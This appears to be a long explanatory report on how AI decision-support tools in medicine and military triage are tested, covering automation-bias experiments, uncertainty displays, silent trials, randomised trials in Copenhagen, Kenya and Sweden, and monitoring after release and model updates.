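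The trial is good evidence that errors in advice do damage and that a training course does not prevent it. It is weaker evidence of automation bias. No group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap between the groups may come from help that only one of them received.

The same problem affects the best-known experiment with radiologists, by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

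| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences between the rows are still informative. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost none of the benefit of experience.

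Comparison with unaided decisions suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with none.

Showing doctors the reasoning behind advice has not reliably protected them from errors in it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors who saw a misleading answer from a language model often failed to improve on their first diagnosis or did worse, and that revealing the model's reasoning did not help. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with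 an odds ratio of 46 and a confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,800. Doctors tended to rate the misleading answers as neutral or poor, but this did not protect them from being misled.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied the errors a system made on its own, without planting any. Forty-six doctors, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctor's first answer was right and the system's was wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions. The doctors kept their right answer in 31 of these 48, a proportion called relative self-reliance (65 per cent).

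The sources seem to have made a large difference. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. However, the researchers did not assign the sources at random, and doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to judge that a source supported the wrong one. A trial that planted misleading sources could separate the two explanations.

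### Whether planted errors change behaviour

Qazi and colleagues made half of the advice given to one group wrong, a far higher error rate than most hospitals would accept in a product. People who keep catching a system's mistakes will probably start to check everything. The test would then underestimate how readily people follow wrong advice after months without a problem, and overestimate how often they reject correct advice.

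Researchers try to limit this risk. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in trauma care, set the advice at 75 per cent accuracy to get enough errors without making participants distrust the system. The researchers told participants that the system could make mistakes but not how often. Dratsch and colleagues put the incorrect suggestions after a run of correct ones. However, each of these experiments used a single pattern of errors, so none can show how much the error rate mattered.

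People can only become wary of errors they notice. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got four out of five images wrong, which suggests that they did not notice most of the planted errors. Obvious errors are therefore more likely to distort a test than subtle ones, and feedback after each case makes the distortion worse.

An experiment could directly measure how earlier errors affect people's response to a later one. Every participant would see the same planted error at case 50, after either 15 earlier errors or none. Because each person would contribute only one answer, the difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, even with 200 people in each group. A developer who cannot afford such an experiment can at least report how people responded to the first error separately from their responses to the rest.

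### Testing a system's statements of uncertainty

If a system gives a warning when its advice is doubtful, people may not need to find every error themselves. An assessor would first check the model's calibration, but even a well-calibrated system can be confident in most of its errors. For example, if a perfectly calibrated system gives 900 pieces of advice with a stated confidence of 95 per cent and 100 with a stated confidence of 60 per cent, 45 of the first group and 40 of the second will be wrong. More than half of the errors have high stated confidence, so assessors need to know how people respond to those in particular.

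Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared ways of describing an AI's reliability in an experiment with 272 American adults. Participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, using details such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. One group had no AI, and the other four saw its advice with different information:

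- nothing else
- a statement that the AI was 80 per cent accurate overall
- the AI's confidence in each answer
- its accuracy for similar people, alongside the overall figure

To find similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the first model's mistakes. It sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about the relevant group. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the confidence score and the similar-case figure were both low, as they should be, in four cases and both misleadingly high in the other four.

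The last two columns give the odds of following the AI's wrong advice, relative to people who saw only the advice. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without AI (second column) or from the advice-only group (last two columns).

| Group | Correct decisions | Wrong advice, low signals | Wrong advice, high signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
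| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 82.5%* | 0.6* | 2.8* |
| Similar cases | 81.5%* | 0.6* | 1.9* |

*Beyond Confidence Scores*, a later article by the same team (2026), concludes for medicine that showing people the AI's overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all", while showing its performance on similar cases did, and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The results do not support the claim about confident errors. When the signals were misleadingly high, people who saw the similar-case figure followed the wrong advice more often than people who saw only the advice. They followed it somewhat less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant. The similar-case figure could hardly have warned anyone, since the researchers had picked cases in which it was high.

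The evidence against stating overall accuracy is also weaker than it appears. By a rough calculation, the true effect of stating it could range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 5, compared with having no AI, and the researchers recruited the group without AI separately. The similar-case group did only 1.9 points better than the overall-accuracy group, which could easily be chance. The experiment does show that people respond to information about the individual case, which can make their decisions better or worse. However, participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, and a nurse often doesn't find out.

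Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found the same pattern with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. The advice was wrong for half the puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from people's first answers when the label suited the advice (high for right, low for wrong), but by 2 points when it did not. People tended to accept wrong advice with a high label and reject right advice with a low one.

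A warning can also come from outside the system. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without this information (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

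That is a useful gain, though the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The trial may also overstate the benefit of the traffic light, because researchers invented the errors, and other models may catch invented errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. A hospital should test such a warning on errors the system made by itself, and count how many got a green light.

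### When experts disagree about the answer

All these experiments depend on knowing which advice is wrong. After a large accident, six of ten trauma surgeons might choose to treat patient A first, while three choose B and one chooses C. An assessor could treat the majority's choice as the ground truth, but then a system that recommended B would get the same mark as one that recommended C.

Scoring against the spread of opinion keeps this information. One way is to divide each option's votes by those of the most popular option, so that A earns 1 point, B earns 0.5 and C about 0.17. If the system gives probabilities, the assessor can compare them with the panel's 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The surgeons should answer separately before any discussion, because the most senior may otherwise sway the rest. A panel of ten is also a small sample. If six of them choose A, the share of all surgeons who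 would do so could plausibly be from about 26 to 88 per cent.

Both methods give a system a higher score the more closely it agrees with the panel. If most surgeons underestimate a certain injury, a system that judges it correctly will lose points. Patient outcomes can eventually expose that mistake, because it is a factual one. But surgeons who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether to save the patient with the most years to live or the one in the most immediate danger, and outcome records cannot settle that disagreement.

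### Matching a chosen medic

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment on decisions where people may disagree about the right answer. Conventional tests of AI require people to agree on the right outcomes, which they often do not in battlefield triage (DARPA, 2022). The programme instead measures how closely an algorithm matches a chosen human decision-maker. Its algorithms are meant to make decisions themselves, not just support human ones, but assessors could use the same measurement for systems that give advice.

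The process starts with scenarios that reveal a person's priorities. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early set in which each answer is labelled for an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion, rather than as right or wrong. The person's choices determine their score on each attribute, and developers set the algorithm to aim for the same scores. In Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a developer explains that a language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a simple formula then picks the option closest to the target.

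For example, "merit focus" is the tendency to prioritise patients who are not to blame for the situation. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 on it, and the language model rates "treat the victim first" at 0.9 and "treat the attacker first" at 0.1. These ratings are 0.1 and 0.7 away from the medic's score, so the algorithm chooses the closer option and treats the victim first. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the final step as calculating an alignment score between the person and the algorithm and testing whether it predicts willingness to delegate.

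In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The scenarios covered merit focus, loyalty to one's own unit, personal safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones. Participants saw decisions by algorithms that were aligned with them, misaligned or unadjusted. When they had to choose between an aligned and an unadjusted algorithm, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Alignment predicted their trust ratings only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation.

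The attribute scores also predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, so they reflect more than how people answer written questions. British researchers used the programme's methods in trials with medics in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the defence laboratory Dstl, the medics learned only afterwards that the decisions they had reviewed came from AI, so their opinions of AI did not affect the result. Dstl had not published findings when it described the trials in March 2026.

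### Whether agreement makes a decision good

People prefer to delegate to an algorithm that decides as they would, whether or not they have relevant expertise. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. These participants also trusted the AI more when its choices matched their own (odds ratio 1.87). An AI's agreement with untrained people is not evidence that more patients would survive if it were used.

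Agreement with an expert is better evidence, but only if the expert's priorities are acceptable. In one scenario from *ALIGN* (2025), a tool for comparing such algorithms, a thief is more seriously injured than the person who stopped the theft. The unadjusted algorithm treats the thief first, while one aligned to reward good conduct treats the other patient first. Some medics would agree with the second choice, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. An algorithm that perfectly matched a medic's preference for deserving patients or members of their own unit could consistently break this rule.

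An algorithm can also share a medic's priorities but get the facts wrong. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone deciding whether to delegate must weigh an agent's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it. If the algorithm misses internal bleeding, it may leave a dying patient until last, which the medic never intended. An algorithm that recognises the bleeding could well be the better choice, even if its priorities differ slightly from the medic's.

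An assessor can separate these parts. Judgements about injuries have a ground truth, even if it emerges only later, so ordinary accuracy tests apply to them. Law and medical protocol rule out some of the remaining options, regardless of preference. It makes sense to ask what a particular medic would do only for the choices still open, and somebody has to decide which medic to use.

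## What do trials in real settings show that earlier tests cannot?

An algorithm that matches a well-chosen medic in written scenarios could still fail in a field hospital if its data arrive late or nobody has time to read its advice. As *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out, tests on past cases cannot establish whether the information a model needs is available when someone has to decide, or whether clinicians will use the prediction. A trial in a real setting can establish both, but it can also harm people if the system is bad, so developers usually increase people's exposure to the system in steps.

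### Four steps towards routine use

| Step | What it can establish | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Whether the model works on live data while nobody who decides can see its output | Data are missing or late, or errors or the number of alerts exceed a set limit |
| Small supervised pilot | What a few users do with the advice | Users misread it, or supervisors have to step in to prevent harm |
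| Staged roll-out | Whether it still works with ordinary users, other wards and night shifts | Results at a new site fall well below those of the pilot |
| Randomised trial | Whether people are better off than they would be without it | Signs of harm, or a benefit too small to justify the cost |

The team should set its limits before it sees any results. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in women's health, recommends a similar sequence. It advises suspending any system whose required inputs are unavailable or whose performance falls outside the predefined limits.

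A staged roll-out can double as a randomised trial. Suppose the hypothetical hospital has 12 wards and switches on its sepsis alert in two more of them each month. If it chooses the order at random, it can compare wards with and without the alert in the same month. If it switches the alert on everywhere at once and compares this year with last year, a milder flu season could look like a benefit of the alert.

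### What a silent trial can catch

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys would need surgery. On stored images from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, it had an AUROC of 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney.

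The model did poorly in the silent trial mainly because of the file format. It had learned from JPEG images and was now receiving PNG files. The researchers also suspected that the younger age of the children in the silent trial was part of the problem, but adding age and the side of the kidney to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised it to about 0.85. Because the researchers had used the silent trial to find this fix, they retrained the model and checked it in a second silent trial. The AUROC was above 0.90, although the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. No test on the original images could have revealed the file-format problem, because those images were already JPEGs.

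Smaller declines in performance also matter. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent trial of a system that searches clinical notes for harmful immune reactions to treatment. The system did worse in the trial than it had on past notes, which the paper attributes to changes in the patients and how staff wrote the notes. Its severity grades matched those of human reviewers for 62 per cent of the 884 notes.

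A silent trial is also the last chance to measure a model's accuracy on people whose care it has not affected. Once nurses can see a sepsis alert, they may treat the patient early enough to prevent sepsis, and a good alert will then count as a false alarm. Results from the silent period can also help with the next step, as in an NHS evaluation of AI for chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, where they informed the system's settings and safety documents.

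Hiding the system's output from staff creates an ethical problem if the output suggests that they have missed a dying patient. The trial team needs to decide beforehand whether anyone will look at the output while patients are still in the hospital, and what that person may do about it.

### DECIDE-AI and the first live users

In a pilot, the advice reaches the people who decide, and can affect patients, for the first time. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that an international group of experts published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report about this stage. Among other things, it covers:

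- users: how the researchers chose them, what training they had, how often they agreed with the system and how their performance changed with experience
- workflow: when in the process the advice arrived, who made the final decision and whether the system changed the way people worked
- errors: how the researchers looked for them, how often they occurred, their apparent causes and any effect on patients
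- changes: what the team altered in the system during the study, when and why, and how the results differed afterwards

DECIDE-AI covers the stage between tests of the model alone and large randomised trials, both of which have their own guidelines. At this stage, the system and the way people use it are still changing. If users misunderstand an alert in the first week of a pilot, the team can reword it and report the change. In a large trial, the same change could leave readers unsure which version had produced the result. Pilots are usually too small to show that patients benefit, so the guideline makes a comparison group optional.

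The DECIDE-AI guideline covers only how studies are reported, so a team that did not study how users learned to use the system can satisfy the item on user learning by saying so and giving a reason. The guideline has no item on users' trust because its expert group knew of no commonly accepted way to measure it.

### Operational testing in defence

The closest military equivalent is operational testing, in which military units carry out missions with the equipment in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. In developmental tests, by contrast, engineers check whether the equipment meets its specification. US law generally requires operational tests before a major weapon system goes into full production. It also requires that typical military users take part, which should rule out crews chosen for their exceptional skill.

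A hospital can run its trial on real patients, but an army has to simulate its enemy, so the result depends on how closely the scenario matches the eventual war. Missiles and aircraft are also expensive, which limits the number of runs and makes rare errors hard to find. Operational tests still revealed Patriot's misclassification problem before the system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but a test can prevent harm only if someone has the authority to act on a bad result.

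### Listening for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, their chances of survival depend on how soon a bystander starts chest compressions. An emergency dispatcher can talk the caller through them, but must first recognise the cardiac arrest. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the call.

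In Copenhagen, a system transcribed emergency calls and estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, it gave no reasons for its predictions. After researchers tested it on 108,607 recorded calls, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*) ran the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019.

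| | Model, recorded calls | Model, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | – | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model was almost exactly as accurate on live calls as it had been on recorded ones. But the test on recorded calls did not show that an undersized server would leave a quarter of the live calls unprocessed, or how dispatchers would respond to the alerts.

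Whenever the system detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer selected at random whether the dispatcher would see an alert. The main analysis covered 654 of these calls, in which the patient really was in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the true effect could range from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 7. Dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, even though the alert typically appeared about 20 seconds before that.

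The effect was small partly because there was little room for improvement. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a 10-point difference, the gap between the model and the dispatchers in the earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5 per cent of the arrests in the analysis, so even perfect recognition would have fallen short of 10 points. Even without alerts, dispatchers recognised most of the arrests that the system could detect. Comparing two overall scores could not have shown this overlap.

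Dispatchers also had reasons to doubt the alerts. More than four in five were false, and the protocol was to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately after an alert. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest. Many cities might accept that, but whoever runs the ambulance service should decide, not a dispatcher in the middle of a call.

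Blomberg and colleagues say they should have trained the dispatchers more. A small pilot of the kind DECIDE-AI describes could have shown how often dispatchers ignored alerts, and why, before the 16-month trial began. The trial may also have underestimated the benefit, because the same dispatchers took calls with and without alerts and could have learned from the alerts they saw.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

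Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients. Its AI Consult tool sends what the officer types to a language model, then shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Penda settled on this design after trying decision trees and an earlier language-model tool. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

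Errors of this kind are process measures, which describe the care that people receive, whereas outcomes describe what happens to them. In the randomised trial that followed, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

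The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers instead of individual patients, because an officer who had used the tool for one patient might remember its advice with the next. This avoids the problem in Copenhagen but requires a larger trial, since patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The researchers allowed for this with a design effect of 1.5, which means 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

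The table gives results for some of the measures. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with AI Consult, after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers.

| Measure | Kind | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | Outcome | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | Outcome | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Process | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
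| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Process | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | Process | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |

The tool improved the notes but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2 per cent) than without it (2.0 per cent). Adjustment reversed the direction of this difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The AI group included 329 of the 353 patients at one clinic but only 90 of 675 at another. Neither the raw nor the adjusted difference is clear evidence of an effect.

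A modest benefit remains possible. The researchers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent. A tool that prevented one failure in five could still be well worth having, since the language model cost only 4 US cents per patient. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than 50,000 patients to detect an effect of that size. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe, but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference does not prove equal safety.

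The better notes are weaker evidence of better care than they seem, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The reviewers may partly have been grading the language model's writing. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem. In two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic doctors who examined and treated the same patients assessed the plans without knowing which were written before the feedback and which after, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This is a much better check on a diagnosis than reading the notes, but it doesn't show whether patients recover sooner.

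Whether users follow advice is an even less direct measure of outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts in the Kenyan trial, and the experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases. The officers followed it fully in 20 per cent, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent, and the experts thought their response justified in only 28 per cent. More compliance would probably have helped, but a clinic should not aim for full compliance, because about 4 per cent of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

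### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The AI therefore both advised radiologists and replaced some of their readings.

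ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) notes that in the trial's early results, radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and 29 per cent more cancers were detected. These are useful process measures, but a programme could also raise detection by finding cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancer, which is cancer that screening does not detect and that is found before the next round or within two years of the last one.

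*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a set margin, here 20 per cent. The upper end of the interval is an 18 per cent increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, which is also compatible with no reduction in interval cancers.

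Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent with AI, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Many of the other 65 or so may be cancers that the next round would have caught, and earlier treatment may help those women. Some may be harmless cancers, and finding them raises sensitivity but leads to unnecessary treatment.

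There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI, 75 against 89, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Finding out whether fewer women die would take a much longer study. The result is already strong evidence that a health service short of radiologists can use AI to greatly reduce their reading workload without a large increase in missed cancers.

### How many systems get an outcome trial

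Few medical AI products have evidence of this kind. Of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to an analysis reported by HealthDay (2026).

Published trials look more encouraging. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) reviewed 86 trials, of which 70 (81 per cent) reported a positive main result. The share of medical AI that helps patients may be lower, because researchers may be more likely to publish positive results and a trial can succeed on a process measure, such as the number of abnormalities found. A buyer should therefore check what the main measure was before treating a positive trial as evidence of benefit.

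### Trials that outlast the model

Women joined MASAI in 2021 and 2022, but its results for interval cancer did not appear until January 2026. The Kenyan trial was much faster, with 14 days of follow-up, but it tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time its results came out in 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a "temporal benchmark", not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

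How much of an old trial result applies to a newer model depends on what limited the benefit in that trial. In Copenhagen, a newer model with far fewer false alerts might well have changed how dispatchers responded. In Kenya, the experts already approved of most of the red-alert advice, so better advice may do little if officers still follow only part of it. Some findings hardly depend on the model, such as how often treatment fails without AI and how many patients a trial needs. Safety findings are harder to carry over, because a newer model may make fewer mistakes but the ones it makes may be more convincing.

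Researchers often use one version of the model for the whole trial so that everyone knows what was tested. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking the model even before the silent trial. Researchers can also run a new version silently on the same patients while the trial continues and, if it does better, add a third group that uses it. They would need more patients and would have to decide in advance when a version can be added, but they could compare the new version with both the old one and unaided care.

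Trials in real settings work best when outcomes appear quickly. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, take up to two years to emerge, so a supplier that replaces its screening model every year will never have complete results for the version it is selling.

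## How is an assessment kept valid after release and updates?

A trial shows how one version of a system worked for the people who used it at the time. After release, the patients, the users and the software all change, so a hospital has to keep checking whether its evidence still applies.

### Why an assessment expires

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of drift in the data a system receives. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, for example when a hospital opens a cancer ward. In concept drift, the link between patients' characteristics and the outcome changes, for example when a new laboratory machine gives higher readings for equally ill patients.

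Drift can be sudden or slow. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) notes that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably during it. As an example of slow drift, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration. Over time, it produced more false alarms and a smaller share of its alerts were correct. They also cite an analysis of AI radiology devices, 44.9 per cent of which had received software updates.

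Users' habits change too. A nurse who checked every alert in the first month may have stopped by the sixth month, and a ward may use the scores for purposes nobody tested.

### A monitoring scheme

The hypothetical hospital would first log each score from its sepsis alert, along with the software version, the readings used to calculate the score and how old those readings were. It would also record whether an alert appeared, what the nurse did and what happened to the patient. The table adapts the scheme that Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose. The triggers are illustrative.

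| What the hospital tracks | Possible trigger | Who investigates | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: missing or old readings, patients' ages | Missing readings double | Data team | Repair the feed and withhold affected scores |
| Model: calibration, correct alerts, results by group | Too few alerts are right | Owner of the model | Restrict use, retest or restore the old version |
| Users: overrides, response times, wrong advice followed | Nurses dismiss nearly all alerts, or almost none | Ward's clinical lead | Interview nurses and change the alert |
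| Workload: tests, treatments, waiting times | Antibiotic use rises but staff find no more sepsis | Service manager | Raise the alert threshold |
| Outcomes: deaths, injuries, near misses | One serious incident | Patient safety team | Suspend the alert and investigate |

An override rate means little by itself, because nurses may be dismissing more alerts out of fatigue or because they have learned to spot the wrong ones. Someone has to review a sample of cases to find the harms and benefits that a log of overrides doesn't show. In a review of 1,469 visits to Kenyan clinics, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, a language model gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. In 118 visits, the model's advice fully addressed an existing risk.

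A trigger should allow for chance. Suppose 20 per cent of alerts were right in the silent trial, and the hospital now has 240 alerts a month. The standard deviation of the monthly figure is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 240) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

If the hospital starts a review whenever the figure is more than two standard deviations below 20 per cent, the limit is about 15 per cent. Chance alone would trigger a review about once in 40 months. If the true share fell to 15 per cent, there would be about an even chance of a review each month. For a ward with only 20 alerts a month, the limit would be 2 per cent, which is almost useless. Small wards and small groups of patients need data collected over longer periods or pooled from several hospitals.

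The hospital should also decide in advance who can withdraw the system. A sensible arrangement would let the senior clinician on duty suspend it immediately and have a committee decide whether to reinstate it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends that hospitals revalidate a model after recalibrating, retraining or temporarily withdrawing it.

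### When good advice makes the model look wrong

Monitoring outcomes can make an accurate model look wrong, because people act on its predictions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 40 per cent risk of returning to hospital within a month. Nurses phone them all and prevent half the returns, so 200 come back instead of 400. The model now appears to have predicted twice the true risk.

Correcting the model could make things worse. If the hospital recalibrates it to 20 per cent and nurses phone only patients with a predicted risk above 30 per cent, the calls stop and 400 of the next 1,000 patients come back.

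*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-negating feedback loop and contrasts it with a self-fulfilling one. If doctors give less treatment to patients who are predicted to die, some who would have lived may die, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes which models can cause this harm and, after release, still do well at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. It adds that a fall in this ability, which AUROC measures, may be a sign of benefit. AUROC after release therefore cannot show whether a system is still helping.

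One remedy is to hide the advice for a random sample, as in the Copenhagen trial. If nurses did not see the risk for 100 of the 1,000 patients, and so did not phone them, about 40 of the 100 (40%) would return, compared with 180 of the other 900 (20%). The hospital would learn that the model is well calibrated and that the calls work. However, hiding the advice is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the advice helps.

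*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding small random amounts to a system's predictions to detect feedback, where the predictions influence the system's own later data. In the simplest case, tomorrow's prediction rises by a fixed fraction of the amount added today. If that fraction is 0.3, adding 2 points today adds 0.6 tomorrow. Because the added amounts are random, a consistent link between them and later predictions shows that there is feedback. The paper's example is a search engine, but in a hospital even a small change could push a patient's score below the alert threshold. The method also doesn't show whether patients benefited from the feedback.

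### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its model to deal with drift has changed the product that the regulator assessed. In the United States, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can then make the changes that the FDA authorised without a new marketing application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

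Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain. For a sepsis alert, the contents might be:

- planned modifications: retrain the model once a year on the same kinds of data
- methods for developing, validating and introducing them: test each version on 5,000 recent stays kept out of training, require a minimum sensitivity in every age group, and run it silently for a month
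- an assessment of their impact: estimate how many more alerts each nurse would receive, and what harm a failed update could do

Performance can still decline under a plan. If each version is allowed to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points without breaking the rule. The manufacturer should therefore also compare every version with the original.

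### When the supplier changes the language model

Many tools send text to a language model that another company runs. If the supplier replaces that model, the tool's advice can change even though nobody has changed the tool itself. A change control plan is poorly suited to this because the toolmaker may not know what will change or when. The toolmaker should ask the supplier for a fixed version and for notice before withdrawing it.

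Sebin and Karaman Sebin want the amount of retesting to be in proportion to the change. For a new language model, a cautious developer would retest:

- accuracy on the old test cases, in several wordings, and on cases recorded after the new model's training ended
- the tool's instructions, which someone wrote to suit the old model
- the format of the answers, since a changed heading could stop the software from displaying a red warning
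- unsafe advice, and whether the model still declines cases outside its intended use
- any automatic grader, if that has changed as well
- users' responses to the new model's mistakes

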